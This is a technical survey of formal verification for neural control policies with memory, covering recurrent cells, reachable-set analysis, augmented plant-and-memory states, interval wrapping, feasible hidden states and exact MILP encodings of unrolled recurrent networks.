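# Formal verification of recurrent and history-dependent neural control policies

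## Controllers with memory and what it means to verify them

A neural control policy is a controller that contains a neural network. It takes in sensor readings and outputs commands for motors, valves or control surfaces. The physical system that receives those commands is called the plant, as is the mathematical model that represents it in a proof. The plant and policy form a closed loop, in which each feeds the other. Formal verification attempts to prove mathematically, rather than by test runs, that this loop meets a written requirement, for instance that a drone never comes within a metre of a wall. Falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as the search for an input that breaks the requirement, is weaker because failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists.

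Most research on verifying neural control loops assumes that the policy is a fixed function from the plant's current state to the current action. A controller with incomplete sensor readings usually does not have this form, because it has to carry information from one time step to the next.

### Position without velocity

In the cart-pole swing-up task, a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to swing a hinged pole upright and keep it there. Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, gave a learned controller only the cart's position and the pole's angle, with no velocities. A pole ten degrees off vertical and falling needs a different push from one ten degrees off vertical and rising, but both produce the same reading. Any function of the current reading alone therefore gives the same push in both cases.

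They made the task harder by changing the pole's length between episodes without giving the controller that length. A policy with an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network, described below) solved the task every time, and a feedforward policy, which has no memory, failed entirely. A feedforward policy given the velocities solved it only part of the time, because the pole's length can be inferred only from how the system responds to pushes.

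This situation is called partial observability. The plant has a state s_t at time t, but the policy receives only an observation o_t that depends on the state, possibly with noise. The best action may then depend on the entire history of observations and actions up to time t. Practical controllers keep a summary of this history rather than all of it, usually in one of three forms.

The simplest form of memory is a stacked history, which gives a feedforward network a fixed number of past observations, and often past actions, as one long input. Two successive positions p_{t-1} and p_t, taken Δ seconds apart, are enough to estimate velocity as (p_t − p_{t-1})/Δ. The network is still an ordinary feedforward one, which makes verification much easier, but it has no access to anything older than the window. In another of Heess and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm must reach for a target whose position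 appears only in the first observation of an 80-step episode. A stack of ten observations would no longer contain that observation by the eleventh step.

A recurrent layer has no such fixed window. It carries a vector, the hidden state h_t, which it updates from the previous hidden state and the new observation, h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t). A readout then turns h_t into an action. Training normally determines what the hidden state stores, though apparently it doesn't have to. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part at its random initial weights, trained only the rest, and still got performance close to that of fully trained networks on most of their tasks. Because a random encoding can serve as working memory, it is hard to judge whether a hidden state is sensible by inspecting it.

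The third form is an estimator, an algorithm with its own state that reconstructs the plant's state from measurements. The neural network then acts on the estimate. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of the plant, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects the prediction by a weighted share of the difference. A more general version maintains a full probability distribution over states. Heess and colleagues name two drawbacks of this version, that it needs a model and that its updates require heavy computation.

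Estimators and recurrent layers are closely related. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) covers the classical case of a linear plant with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the Kalman estimate preserves everything in the history that matters for control. In this case, a linear recurrent cell can hold the estimate, multiplied by a fixed matrix, as its hidden state. A proof can use the fact that an engineer derived the filter's update from a model, but a trained cell comes with no such derivation.

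### The update equations

A plain recurrent network updates its hidden state by

```
h_t = σ(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x o_t + b)
```

where W_h and W_x are matrices of weights, b is a vector of biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, applied to each component separately. Two hidden units are enough for the cart. Leave σ out for a moment, let the first unit copy the current position, and let the second compute the current position minus the first unit's previous value. The hidden state is then (p_t, p_t − p_{t-1}), the position and, up to the factor Δ, the velocity.

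Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over many time steps because they overwrite their whole hidden state at every step, and the gradient tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through them. Heess and colleagues found the plain network considerably worse than the LSTM on the variable-length cartpole task, which had episodes of 350 steps, and suspected that this difficulty was the cause.

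The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, and three gates that control what enters it, what stays in it and what leaves it. In the standard form, which *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) sets out, the update reads

```
f_t = σ(W_f [h_{t-1}, o_t] + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i [h_{t-1}, o_t] + b_i)       input gate
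q_t = σ(W_q [h_{t-1}, o_t] + b_q)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g [h_{t-1}, o_t] + b_g)    candidate content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t         cell state
h_t = q_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                   output
```

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, with values between 0 and 1, the square brackets join two vectors into one, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. (The output gate is usually written o, but o already denotes the observation here.) When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, a component of the cell state passes to the next step almost unchanged, and this can continue for hundreds of steps.

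*A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) points out that an LSTM carries forward both the cell state c_t, which changes slowly, and the hidden state h_t, which changes quickly. A layer of 64 units therefore adds 128 numbers to what a verifier has to track. Papers also use the name LSTM for different designs. The original had no forget gate, while the version in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) lets the gates read the cell state as well, so a bound derived for one variant may not hold for another.

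The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate cell state. A single update gate replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates. Each component of the new hidden state is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value, and the update gate sets the weights. A reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state is used to compute the candidate. There is no output gate, so the rest of the network receives the whole hidden state at every step.

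### The standard picture for a policy without memory

Verification of neural feedback loops developed mainly for memoryless policies u = N(x), in which a feedforward network N maps the plant state x to the control u. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) verifies such a loop by considering its reachable sets. The reachable set R_t contains every state the closed loop can be in at step t if it starts in a given set X_0 and disturbances stay within stated limits. R_0 is X_0, and applying the policy and the plant's equations to every state in R_t gives R_{t+1}. If none of the sets R_0, R_1, …, R_T touches the unsafe set, the loop is safe for T steps. If R_T also lies inside a goal region, the loop is certain to reach that region by step T.

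Computing these sets exactly is infeasible for all but small problems, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set such as a box that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. The approximation must not omit reachable states, so that if it avoids the unsafe region, the true reachable set does too. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the loop never enters.

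A verification method is sound if every case it declares safe is safe. It is complete if it eventually declares safe every safe case in the class of problems it accepts. A sound but incomplete method raises false alarms, while an unsound one can give a false all-clear, which is worse. Completeness takes a lot of computation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that checking a property of even a single ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a closed loop, the safety proof is about the plant model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the model and its disturbance limits cover what the machine does.

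### One neuron, worked through

The ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is the most common activation function in this literature. It returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a loop small enough to check by hand. The state x is one number, the policy has one ReLU neuron with output y = ReLU(2x − 1), and the plant moves to

```
x_next = x − ½ y
```

The starting set is the interval [0, 2], and the unsafe set is everything at or below −1.2.

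Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. For x between 0 and 2, the neuron's input z = 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 3. Since z can be negative or positive, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that it could either output zero or pass its input through. Its output lies between 0 and 3. The next state is x minus half this output, which the method bounds by [−1.5, 2]. This interval is a valid over-approximation, but it overlaps the unsafe set, so the method does not prove safety.

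The trouble is that the calculation paired the smallest x with the largest y, although y is large only when x is large. Everett and colleagues make this point about methods that first bound the controls and then apply the extreme controls at every state. Their remedy is to bound the network's output by linear functions of its input, which preserves the link between the two. On the interval from −1 to 3, the ReLU lies below the straight line ¾(z + 1) and above the line z. In terms of x,

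```
2x − 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.5x
```

Substituting the upper bound gives x_next ≥ x − 0.75x = 0.25x, which is at least 0. Substituting the lower bound gives x_next ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The next state therefore lies in [0, 0.5], well clear of the unsafe set. This interval is exact in this small example. In a real network, each unstable ReLU leaves some slack, which accumulates over many steps because it becomes part of the next step's input set. Everett and colleagues ran their linear-bound method on a system with 270 states and split large starting sets into pieces to limit the slack.

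Case splitting is the other way to handle an unstable ReLU. For x up to 0.5, the neuron outputs 0 and the state does not change. For x above 0.5, the neuron outputs 2x − 1 and the state moves to exactly 0.5. Each case is linear, so the analysis loses no precision, but a network with n unstable units can have up to 2^n combinations of cases. The second step of this loop needs no split, because x is now in [0, 0.5] and the neuron's input lies between −1 and 0, so the unit is stable and outputs zero.

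With one step of memory, the same controller's neuron acts on a stored value h, the position one step earlier, with h equal to x at the start. After one step, x lies in [0, 0.5] as before, and h lies in [0, 2]. A tool that stores these two ranges separately must allow for x = 0 together with h = 2, which would send the state to −1.5 and trigger an alarm. In the actual loop, h = 2 occurs only with x = 0.5, and the state never falls below −1. The false alarm comes from losing the relation between the memory and the plant, not from the linear bounds inside the network.

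### Three questions that share one name

Papers use "verification" for at least three different claims about a policy, and proving one does not prove the others.

Robustness to input noise is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns the network alone. It holds if the network's output stays within acceptable bounds for every input in a small region of noise around a given reading. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and no allowed error in its lidar readings may lead the policy to choose "forward". Verification tools work best on this kind of property, in large part because it leaves out the plant. Leaving out the plant also limits what the proof shows, because a policy can pass this test at every step and still fail over time. Suppose the plant adds the control to its state, the right control is zero, and the proof guarantees an output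 within 0.01 of that. After 500 steps the state may have drifted by 5.

The output of a controller with memory depends on its hidden state as well as the current reading, so noise in earlier readings also affects the action. The analyst must therefore specify which hidden states to consider, ideally only the feasible ones, which some real interaction between policy and plant can produce.

According to Marzari and colleagues, most existing methods avoid that choice by perturbing the inputs over a fixed number of steps. Their comparison table lists only two methods that accept recurrent networks, and both analyse single decisions rather than trajectories.

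The reachable-set recursion establishes that the closed loop is safe over a fixed number of steps. It needs a model of the plant, a starting set and a horizon T, and the result does not cover steps after T. When the policy has memory, the plant state alone no longer determines the next action, so the sets must cover the plant state and the policy's memory together. These joint sets have more dimensions, and a loose over-approximation includes combinations of memory and plant state that no run produces.

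Safety or stability for all time is the strongest of the three. Safety means that the loop never enters the unsafe set, however long it runs. Stability means, roughly, that the loop settles near a desired state and stays there after small disturbances. No finite list of reachable sets proves either property by itself, but safety can be proved by finding a set of safe states that the loop cannot leave. For the memoryless loop above, [0, 2] is such a set, because every state in it moves to a state in [0, 0.5], which lies inside [0, 2]. The bound for one step therefore holds for every later step.

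For a policy with memory, a set of this kind must also confine the hidden state, including any part of it that never settles. The effect of the hidden state's initial value may also never fade, so two runs with identical observations but different initial hidden states can keep producing different actions.

Wang and colleagues construct a small GRU that shows the effect. All its gates sit at one half, and one component of its hidden state ignores the observations and follows

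```
w_t = ½ w_{t-1} + ½ tanh(2 w_{t-1})
```

This component stays at 0 if it starts at 0, and at about 0.96 if it starts there, so no sequence of observations brings the two copies together. The output is unaffected because their readout discards this component, but a trained readout might not.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence of any length raises the output to one half or more. The proof shows that such networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, machines that move between finitely many states at random, for which the corresponding question was already known to be undecidable. The theorem concerns the network alone, without a plant constraining its inputs, and it rules out a universal procedure but not a proof for a particular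 network. If the set of input symbols is finite and the sequence length has a fixed bound, this obstacle disappears because there are only finitely many sequences to check. Without such a bound, Bollig recommends looking for restricted classes of networks or suitable abstractions of the networks.

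## Treating memory as part of the system's state

Because the plant state alone does not determine the next action of a policy with memory, verification methods work with an augmented state (x_t, m_t), which joins the plant state x_t and everything the policy remembers, m_t. The update of this pair needs no further history:

```
o_t            = g(x_t, v_t)          observation, with sensor noise v_t
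(u_t, m_{t+1}) = π(o_t, m_t)          policy: action and new memory
x_{t+1}        = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)     plant, with disturbance w_t
```

Here m_t is the policy's memory just before it reads o_t. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses this form for recurrent policies. When several policies share one plant, the state includes all of their memories. Nearly every method for verifying policies with memory starts from some version of this form.

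Requirements usually concern only the plant. In Hosseini and colleagues' notation, for instance, a requirement is a formula about quantities such as positions and angles, with no reference to hidden states. The unsafe set in the augmented space therefore pairs each unsafe plant state with every possible memory. Dropping the memory between stages of a long calculation changes the system being verified, even when the requirement doesn't refer to memory. If a verifier computes the reachable plant states ten steps at a time and restarts from them with a blank memory, it verifies a controller whose memory is reset every ten steps.

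### Writing out each kind of memory

In a plain recurrent layer, the memory is the previous hidden state, m_t = h_{t-1}. The network's update equation turns m_t into m_{t+1}, and the readout computes the action from m_{t+1}. An LSTM's memory also includes the cell state.

A stacked history fits the same form as a shift register, a row of storage slots whose contents move along by one place at every step. Suppose a feedforward network N reads the current observation and k past ones, held in slots m¹ to mᵏ:

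```
u_t         = N(o_t, m¹_t, …, mᵏ_t)
m¹_{t+1}    = o_t
mⁱ_{t+1}    = mⁱ⁻¹_t        for i = 2, …, k
```

A register stores the policy's recent observations, adding the newest at one end and dropping the oldest from the other. If the policy also reads its past actions, a second register stores them in the same way.

This encoding needs no new theory of neural networks, because N is still feedforward and copying a number is a linear operation that adds no approximation error of its own. Everett and colleagues handle plants whose next state is a linear function of state and control plus bounded noise, with a network whose input is a linear function of the state, also with bounded noise. Adding a register to such a loop gives another loop of the same class with larger matrices. An error in a sensor reading reaches the network immediately and then stays in the register for k more steps, so a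 model that stores the noise-free value omits behaviors that can occur, and a proof built on it is unsound. Drawing fresh noise for the stored copy is sound but looser, because it allows the stored reading to differ from the one the network received.

The difficulty is the number of variables. Fifty past observations of 40 numbers each add 2,000 variables to the plant's own, whereas the largest test that Everett and colleagues report has 270 states. A box in 2,000 dimensions is still easy to store because it needs only two numbers per variable, but the variables form about two million pairs, and any pair may be related. Splitting the set into smaller pieces is infeasible if every variable needs a split, because cutting each range in half just once makes 2^2000 pieces.

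The true reachable set is much thinner than the state space that contains it. If a plant has 12 state variables and no noise or disturbance, and the starting memory is a fixed function of the starting state, then the 12 starting values determine everything in the register, however long it is. The reachable set therefore has at most 12 dimensions in a 2,012-dimensional space. Noise and disturbances thicken the set, but the register's entries remain closely tied to one another and to the plant.

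With an estimator the memory is the estimate itself. A Kalman filter with a fixed gain L, in the version that predicts one step ahead, gives

```
u_t     = N(m_t)
m_{t+1} = A m_t + B u_t + L (o_t − C m_t)
```

where A, B and C are the filter's model of the plant and its sensors. This memory has as many variables as the plant model, so the augmented state is about twice the size of the plant state. The filter's model and the plant f appear separately in the augmented system, which means that a proof can cover a filter whose model is somewhat wrong. Analysts often track the error x_t − m_t in place of m_t, because for a linear plant with an exact filter model the control cancels out of its update.

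Some filters also carry a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the estimate is. In the ordinary Kalman filter, this matrix does not depend on the measurements, so an analyst can compute its values in advance. The extended Kalman filter re-linearises a nonlinear plant around each new estimate, so its covariance does depend on the measurements and must be included in the memory. This adds 78 numbers for a plant with 12 state variables.

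### A stable loop that a box cannot prove safe

So far the reduction looks like bookkeeping. The difficulty is the one that caused a false alarm in the one-neuron loop with memory, where separate ranges for position and memory lost the relation between them. Over many steps it gets much worse, as a loop with two variables and no neurons shows. The plant moves by whatever the policy commands, and the policy pushes back by half of the position it remembers from one step earlier:

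```
x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t
u_t     = −0.5 m_t
m_{t+1} = x_t
```

The starting position x_0 lies anywhere in [−1, 1], and the memory starts with a copy of it, m_0 = x_0. Following the equations by hand gives

```
(x_0, m_0) = ( x_0,        x_0     )
(x_1, m_1) = ( 0.5 x_0,    x_0     )
(x_2, m_2) = ( 0,          0.5 x_0 )
(x_3, m_3) = ( −0.25 x_0,  0       )
```

The position overshoots slightly, then decays to zero, and never leaves [−1, 1]. Eliminating the memory gives x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5 x_{t−1}, whose characteristic equation λ² − λ + 0.5 = 0 has roots (1 ± i)/2. Both roots have modulus 0.71, so the loop is stable and its oscillations shrink by about that factor per step.

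Now let a verifier store one interval for x and another for m, both centred on zero, with radii r and q. It knows that x is at most r in size and m at most q, and nothing else. The largest possible value of x − 0.5m then comes from pairing the largest x with the most negative m, so the radii follow

```
r_{t+1} = r_t + 0.5 q_t
q_{t+1} = r_t
```

With r = q = 1 at the start, the radius for the position grows to 1.5, 2, 2.75 and 3.75 over the first four steps. The growth factor per step approaches the positive root of λ² − λ − 0.5 = 0, about 1.37. At step 10 the interval is roughly [−24.4, 24.4], but the true position is exactly zero for every starting point.

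Every arithmetic operation in this calculation was exact, so the growth comes entirely from losing the link between x and m. In the real loop, the remembered position enters with a minus sign and slows the motion because it is close to the current position. Once the two are treated as independent, the worst case always gives m the sign that makes its term add to the motion, as if the minus were a plus. The same thing happens in any linear loop, where propagating a box centred on zero amounts to replacing each coefficient with its absolute value.

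Splitting the starting set delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. If we cut [−1, 1] into 100 pieces of radius 0.01 and run the same calculation on each, the boxes still grow by the same factor, and by step 15 every box has a radius above 1.

### Which sets keep the link

Other descriptions of the same set do much better. The table gives the bound each one puts on the size of x.

| Description of the set | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
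|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for x and m | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 24.4 |
| Intervals for x and x − m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ellipse in x and m | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Line segment (exact) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second row still uses interval arithmetic, but replaces the remembered position m with the difference d = x − m, the distance moved in the last step. In these variables the loop is x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.5d_t and d_{t+1} = −0.5x_t + 0.5d_t, and d starts at exactly zero. After one step both radii are 0.5, and they stay there. The loop therefore never leaves the set where x and d are both at most 0.5 in size, so interval arithmetic can now prove safety for all time, which it could not do in the original variables. The proof does not show that the position settles at zero, because the radii never shrink below 0.5.

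The ellipse shows that too. The quantity

```
V = x² − x m + 0.5 m²
```

halves at every step of this loop, exactly, whatever the values of x and m. It starts at 0.5 or less, and x can never exceed √(2V) in size. The cross term −xm carries the link here. An ellipse without one has its axes parallel to those of x and m, and no such ellipse shrinks under this update.

A line segment describes the set exactly. Both coordinates can be written in terms of the starting position s, so the set at step 1 is every pair (0.5s, s) with s between −1 and 1. The verifier computes the range of x or m only when it has to compare them with the unsafe set. Zonotopes, star sets and hybrid zonotopes generalise this idea to many shared variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines the set of a layer's previous hidden states with the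 set of its new inputs using a "constrained product", which includes a pair only if the same initial state produces both halves, whereas an ordinary product would include every combination.

Keeping the link takes storage and time. For the 2,000-variable register, a box needs 4,000 numbers, an ellipsoid needs about two million for its matrix, and a zonotope needs 2,000 for each shared variable it uses. The usual approximation of a ReLU network adds a new shared variable for each unstable ReLU. A verifier can avoid storing a set by keeping the equations of every earlier step and passing them all to an optimiser. This preserves every link, but the problem grows with each step.

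Hosseini and colleagues compared boxes with this exact alternative on recurrent policies. Their fast method encloses the plant state and memory in a box and carries that box from one step to the next. On a simulated lunar lander, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units, they checked whether the craft's tilt stays within a limit, for three limits and each of the first ten steps. Boxes confirmed 7 of the 30 cases, all within the first three steps and each in about 0.2 seconds or less. On a pendulum, they confirmed none. These counts somewhat overstate the weakness of boxes, because a box can't refute a requirement, and the requirement may be false in some of the remaining cases. Some of the looseness also comes from the ReLU units rather than from the lost link between plant and memory. Still, any looseness in the hidden state is fed back as input at the next step.

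### Memories that no history produces

The box in the two-variable example failed because it contained pairs that never occur. A pair (x, m) is feasible if the closed loop can reach it from an allowed initial plant state and memory under allowed disturbances. A hidden state is feasible if it belongs to at least one feasible pair.

There are two ways to be infeasible, and tighter limits on the memory help with only one of them. Some hidden states never arise at all. Hosseini and colleagues give a small recurrent network that takes two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and has a single memory unit z:

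```
z_t = ReLU( ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b) + z_{t−1} ),     z_0 = 0
```

Since b − a never exceeds a + b, the inputs can never increase z, so it stays at zero. A box bounds the two terms separately, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 2. It therefore allows their difference to be as large as 1, and the upper bound on z grows by 1 at each step. After three steps, the box allows z to be anywhere from 0 to 3, although no sequence of inputs produces any value except zero. The network here runs open loop, so this failure can occur without a plant.

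Other hidden states do occur, but never with the plant state in question. At step 1 of the two-variable loop, x = −0.5 and m = 1 can each occur, but not together, because m = 1 implies that x_0 was 1 and x is now +0.5. Even the exact set of feasible memories would not exclude this pair, so the verifier needs information about which memories occur with which plant states.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much infeasible hidden states can distort a verdict. Their policies use a GRU to steer an agent through a grid with obstacles. For a given situation, they asked what share of hidden states would make the policy choose an action that leads to a collision. On a 4×4 grid, with four hidden units in the GRU, the share was 23.87 per cent when they drew hidden states uniformly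 from the whole range. It was 1.44 per cent when they counted only the feasible hidden states, which they could determine exactly on so small a grid.

A filter trained to recognise feasible hidden states gave almost the same collision rate, 1.42 per cent, and accepted about 127,000 of a million random samples. By subtraction, the rejected hidden states led to a collision about 27 per cent of the time, which makes sense because the network never encountered them in training. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered rates varies a good deal between tasks. On an 8×8 grid the rates were 21 per cent unfiltered and 13 per cent filtered, so most of the apparent risk there was real.

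The test covers only single decisions by small networks, so the results give little evidence of how far a reachable set would inflate over many steps. They do show why including all possible memories as a precaution can make a verdict useless. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues trace false counterexamples for recurrent policies to this practice, since interval methods cannot distinguish realisable hidden states from unrealisable ones.

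The feasible pairs are the reachable set of the augmented system over all time, so finding them exactly is as hard as the verification problem itself. Any practical method has to approximate them, and a trained filter or a collection of recorded runs may leave out a feasible pair, which makes the result unsound. Feasibility also depends on which policy produced the history. Marzari and Marchesini collect hidden states during training, when the agent explores, so their collection includes hidden states from detours that the finished policy might never take.

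### What the memory holds at the start

With an augmented state, a reachability claim must specify a set of initial memory values as well as initial plant states, and whether the claim is true can depend on which memory values are included. Suppose the two-variable loop must keep the magnitude of the position from ever exceeding 1.2.

Recurrent networks usually start with their memory set to zero. The first action is then zero, and the plant stays where it is for one step while the memory fills. After that, the loop follows the same path as before, one step late, and the requirement holds. Zhang and Xu assume zero initial hidden states throughout and say that their method extends easily to other values. They also approximate the plant by a recurrent network, so the assumption fixes the initial memory of both the plant model and the controller.

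A common way to initialize a stacked history is to fill every slot with the first observation, as m_0 = x_0 did above. The requirement holds here too, but the analysis can use it only if the set records that the slots are equal. For a network that infers velocity from successive positions, the repeated observation implies zero velocity. If the plant is already moving at the start, the policy acts on a wrong velocity until real readings have replaced the copies. A proof that covers only plants starting at rest does not cover this case.

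Both conventions describe a controller that has just been switched on. Many safety questions start in the middle of operation, for example with a drone already flying five metres from a wall, and the memory then depends on how the drone got there. Suppose the memory in the two-variable loop may hold any value in [−1, 1], independently of the position. This can happen if someone picks up the machine and puts it down elsewhere without resetting it. With x_0 = 1 and m_0 = −1, the policy pushes the wrong way and the position moves to 1.5. The interval calculation also gave 1.5 at its first step, which was a false alarm there but is correct under this assumption about the memory, so the requirement does not hold.

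Hosseini and colleagues allow for such cases by including a set of initial hidden states in the problem. The safest choice for that set is every value the memory could hold. For a plain recurrent layer with tanh units, this set is easy to write down because each component lies between −1 and 1. A proof for the full set holds however the controller was used before, but it must also cover all the infeasible memories, and the grid experiments suggest that many policies would fail. A narrower set needs its own justification, such as a reachability calculation for the earlier phase of operation that keeps the final memories paired with their corresponding plant states.

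How long the choice of initial memory matters depends on the kind of memory. A register of k slots loses its initial contents after k steps, although the policy's earlier use of them may still affect the plant's state. A recurrent layer has no such limit, as Wang and colleagues show with a small GRU they constructed.

If software can clear the memory while the plant keeps moving, the augmented system needs an extra transition from (x, m) to (x, 0), and any set that the loop never leaves must also contain the result of that transition. In the two-variable loop, a reset before every action would leave the policy with nothing to react to, so the position would never move towards zero. The loop still settles if any two resets are at least two steps apart, because a reset at most doubles V and each step halves it.

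## Exact encoding over a fixed number of steps

The interval calculations for the two-variable loop raised false alarms because a box does not record how the position and the memory are related. An exact method avoids this by never replacing the reachable set with a simpler one. It lists every equation that the plant and the policy obey from step 0 to step T, adds the condition that the requirement fails, and passes the list to a solver. If no values satisfy the list, no run of the model breaks the requirement. Each step's hidden state is the same variable that the next step takes as input, so the list preserves the link between memory and plant.

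In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues applied this idea to a recurrent policy in a closed loop and built a tool called RNSVerify. They knew of no earlier method for verifying systems that contain recurrent networks.

### Copying the network once per step

RNSVerify first removes the recurrence by unrolling, which means copying the network once per time step. For three observations and an initial hidden state of zero, the copies are

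```
h_1 = ReLU(W_x o_1)
h_2 = ReLU(W_h h_1 + W_x o_2)
h_3 = ReLU(W_h h_2 + W_x o_3)
u_3 = ReLU(W_o h_3)
```

where W_o holds the weights of the readout. These equations contain no loop. They describe a feedforward network with the input (o_1, o_2, o_3), in which several layers happen to share their weights. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it gives the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of that length.

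A feedforward network takes in its whole input at the first layer, so the second and third observations must be carried forward to the layers that use them. RNSVerify offers two ways of doing this. "Input on demand" carries the raw readings forward, while "input on start" multiplies every reading by W_x at the first layer and carries the products. For a policy with 2 sensor readings and 16 hidden units, "input on start" carries 16 numbers per observation instead of 2. In either case, the carried numbers must bypass the ReLUs, which would turn negative values into zero.

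The closed loop makes the problem larger still because RNSVerify adds a complete unrolled network for each action, with length 1 for the first action, length 2 for the second, and so on. A ten-step problem therefore contains 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the recurrent layer, although the policy passes through only ten hidden states. Together with the waiting inputs, this makes the problem grow with the cube of the number of steps. The variable counts that Akintunde and colleagues report for a pendulum fit a cubic exactly, rising from 273 at one step to 4,970 at eight steps with input on demand, and to 11,130 with input on start.

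### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

The solver handles mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, and a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can select between them. Researchers first used such encodings on networks without a plant. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), for example, presents a way to check whether a network can produce a particular output. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues extended the approach to closed loops with memoryless policies and implemented it in NSVerify, the tool on which RNSVerify builds.

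For a ReLU with input z and output y, the encoding is

```
y ≥ z        y ≤ z + M δ
y ≥ 0        y ≤ M (1 − δ)        δ = 0 or 1
```

where M is a constant at least as large as any value |z| can take. If δ = 0, the first line forces y to equal z, and the second requires it to be non-negative. If δ = 1, the second line forces y to zero, and y ≥ z then means that z cannot be positive. Each choice of δ therefore gives one piece of the ReLU, and the constraints allow nothing else.

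A MILP solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks one δ, creates one subproblem with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1, and repeats the process on each. A good solver usually rules out large groups of combinations of δ values at once.

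How quickly it does so depends partly on M. With δ free between 0 and 1, the only upper bound the constraints place on y is (z + M)/2. The neuron in the one-neuron loop has an input between −1 and 3. At z = −1 its true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows outputs up to 1 if M is 3, and up to 49.5 if M is 100. A large M therefore barely limits y until the solver has fixed δ, so good bounds on each neuron's input, which allow a smaller M, save work even in an exact method.

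### What a query contains

To check that a condition holds after k steps, RNSVerify combines the constraints for the starting set, the constraints for the observation, policy and plant at each step, and the negation of the condition at step k. Any solution is a complete run that violates the condition. If there is no solution, the condition holds for every starting state in the set. The method is sound and complete for the encoded model, provided the solver finishes.

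Akintunde and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that the policy had to keep upright by pushing left or right with a fixed force. The policy had 16 hidden units and read both the angle and the angular velocity, so the task did not require memory. The pendulum started upright or leaning slightly right, either at rest or moving further right. The requirement was that after n steps the pendulum should not lean left by more than a given angle.

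RNSVerify found a violation for a limit of π/70 (about 0.045 radians) and three steps. The pendulum started upright and at rest, the policy pushed left three times, and the pendulum ended at an angle of −0.046 with a velocity of −0.472. Working through the 2018 paper's pendulum equations by hand with the same three pushes gives −0.046 and −0.473. An engineer can replay any counterexample this way, on the original plant model and with the original network, so an error in the encoding would soon show up.

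At eight steps, which cover 0.4 seconds of motion, input on demand took about 0.7 seconds for each of four angle limits, while input on start took between 239 and 693 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference to problem size, but one encoding has only a little over twice as many variables as the other. The search probably matters more. A solver can stop at the first violating run it finds, but it has to exclude every run to prove that there is none, and a small change in the formulation can affect how soon it finds a violation. With input on demand, the loosest limit took 32 seconds at seven steps and less than one second at eight, so individual solving times are a poor guide to how the method scales.

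### Adding one copy per step

Most of the 55 copies in a ten-step problem recompute hidden states that the problem already contains. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, remove this repetition. They define the output of recurrent layer i at step t directly from the same layer's output one step earlier:

```
y[i]_t = ReLU( W_x y[i−1]_t + W_h y[i]_{t−1} + b )
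```

The previous output y[i]_{t−1} is already a variable in the problem, so each new step adds just one copy of the network and one of the plant. The encoding also handles stacked recurrent layers and a plant that may respond to the same action in more than one way, for example because of wind. Hosseini and Lomuscio report no run times in their short paper.

This encoding is exact only if the constraints use the same variables throughout. The 2023 pseudocode updates the possible plant states and the possible network outputs as two separate sets. Taken literally, it would allow a plant state from one run to be paired with an action from another. The boxes failed because they lost this same link between state and action. The later version by Hosseini and colleagues removes the ambiguity by constraining plant state and hidden state as a pair, (x_t, h_t) = e(x_{t−1}, h_{t−1}), where e is one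 step of the whole closed loop. They call this recursive MILP and prove that step t needs at most t + 1 times as many variables as a single step.

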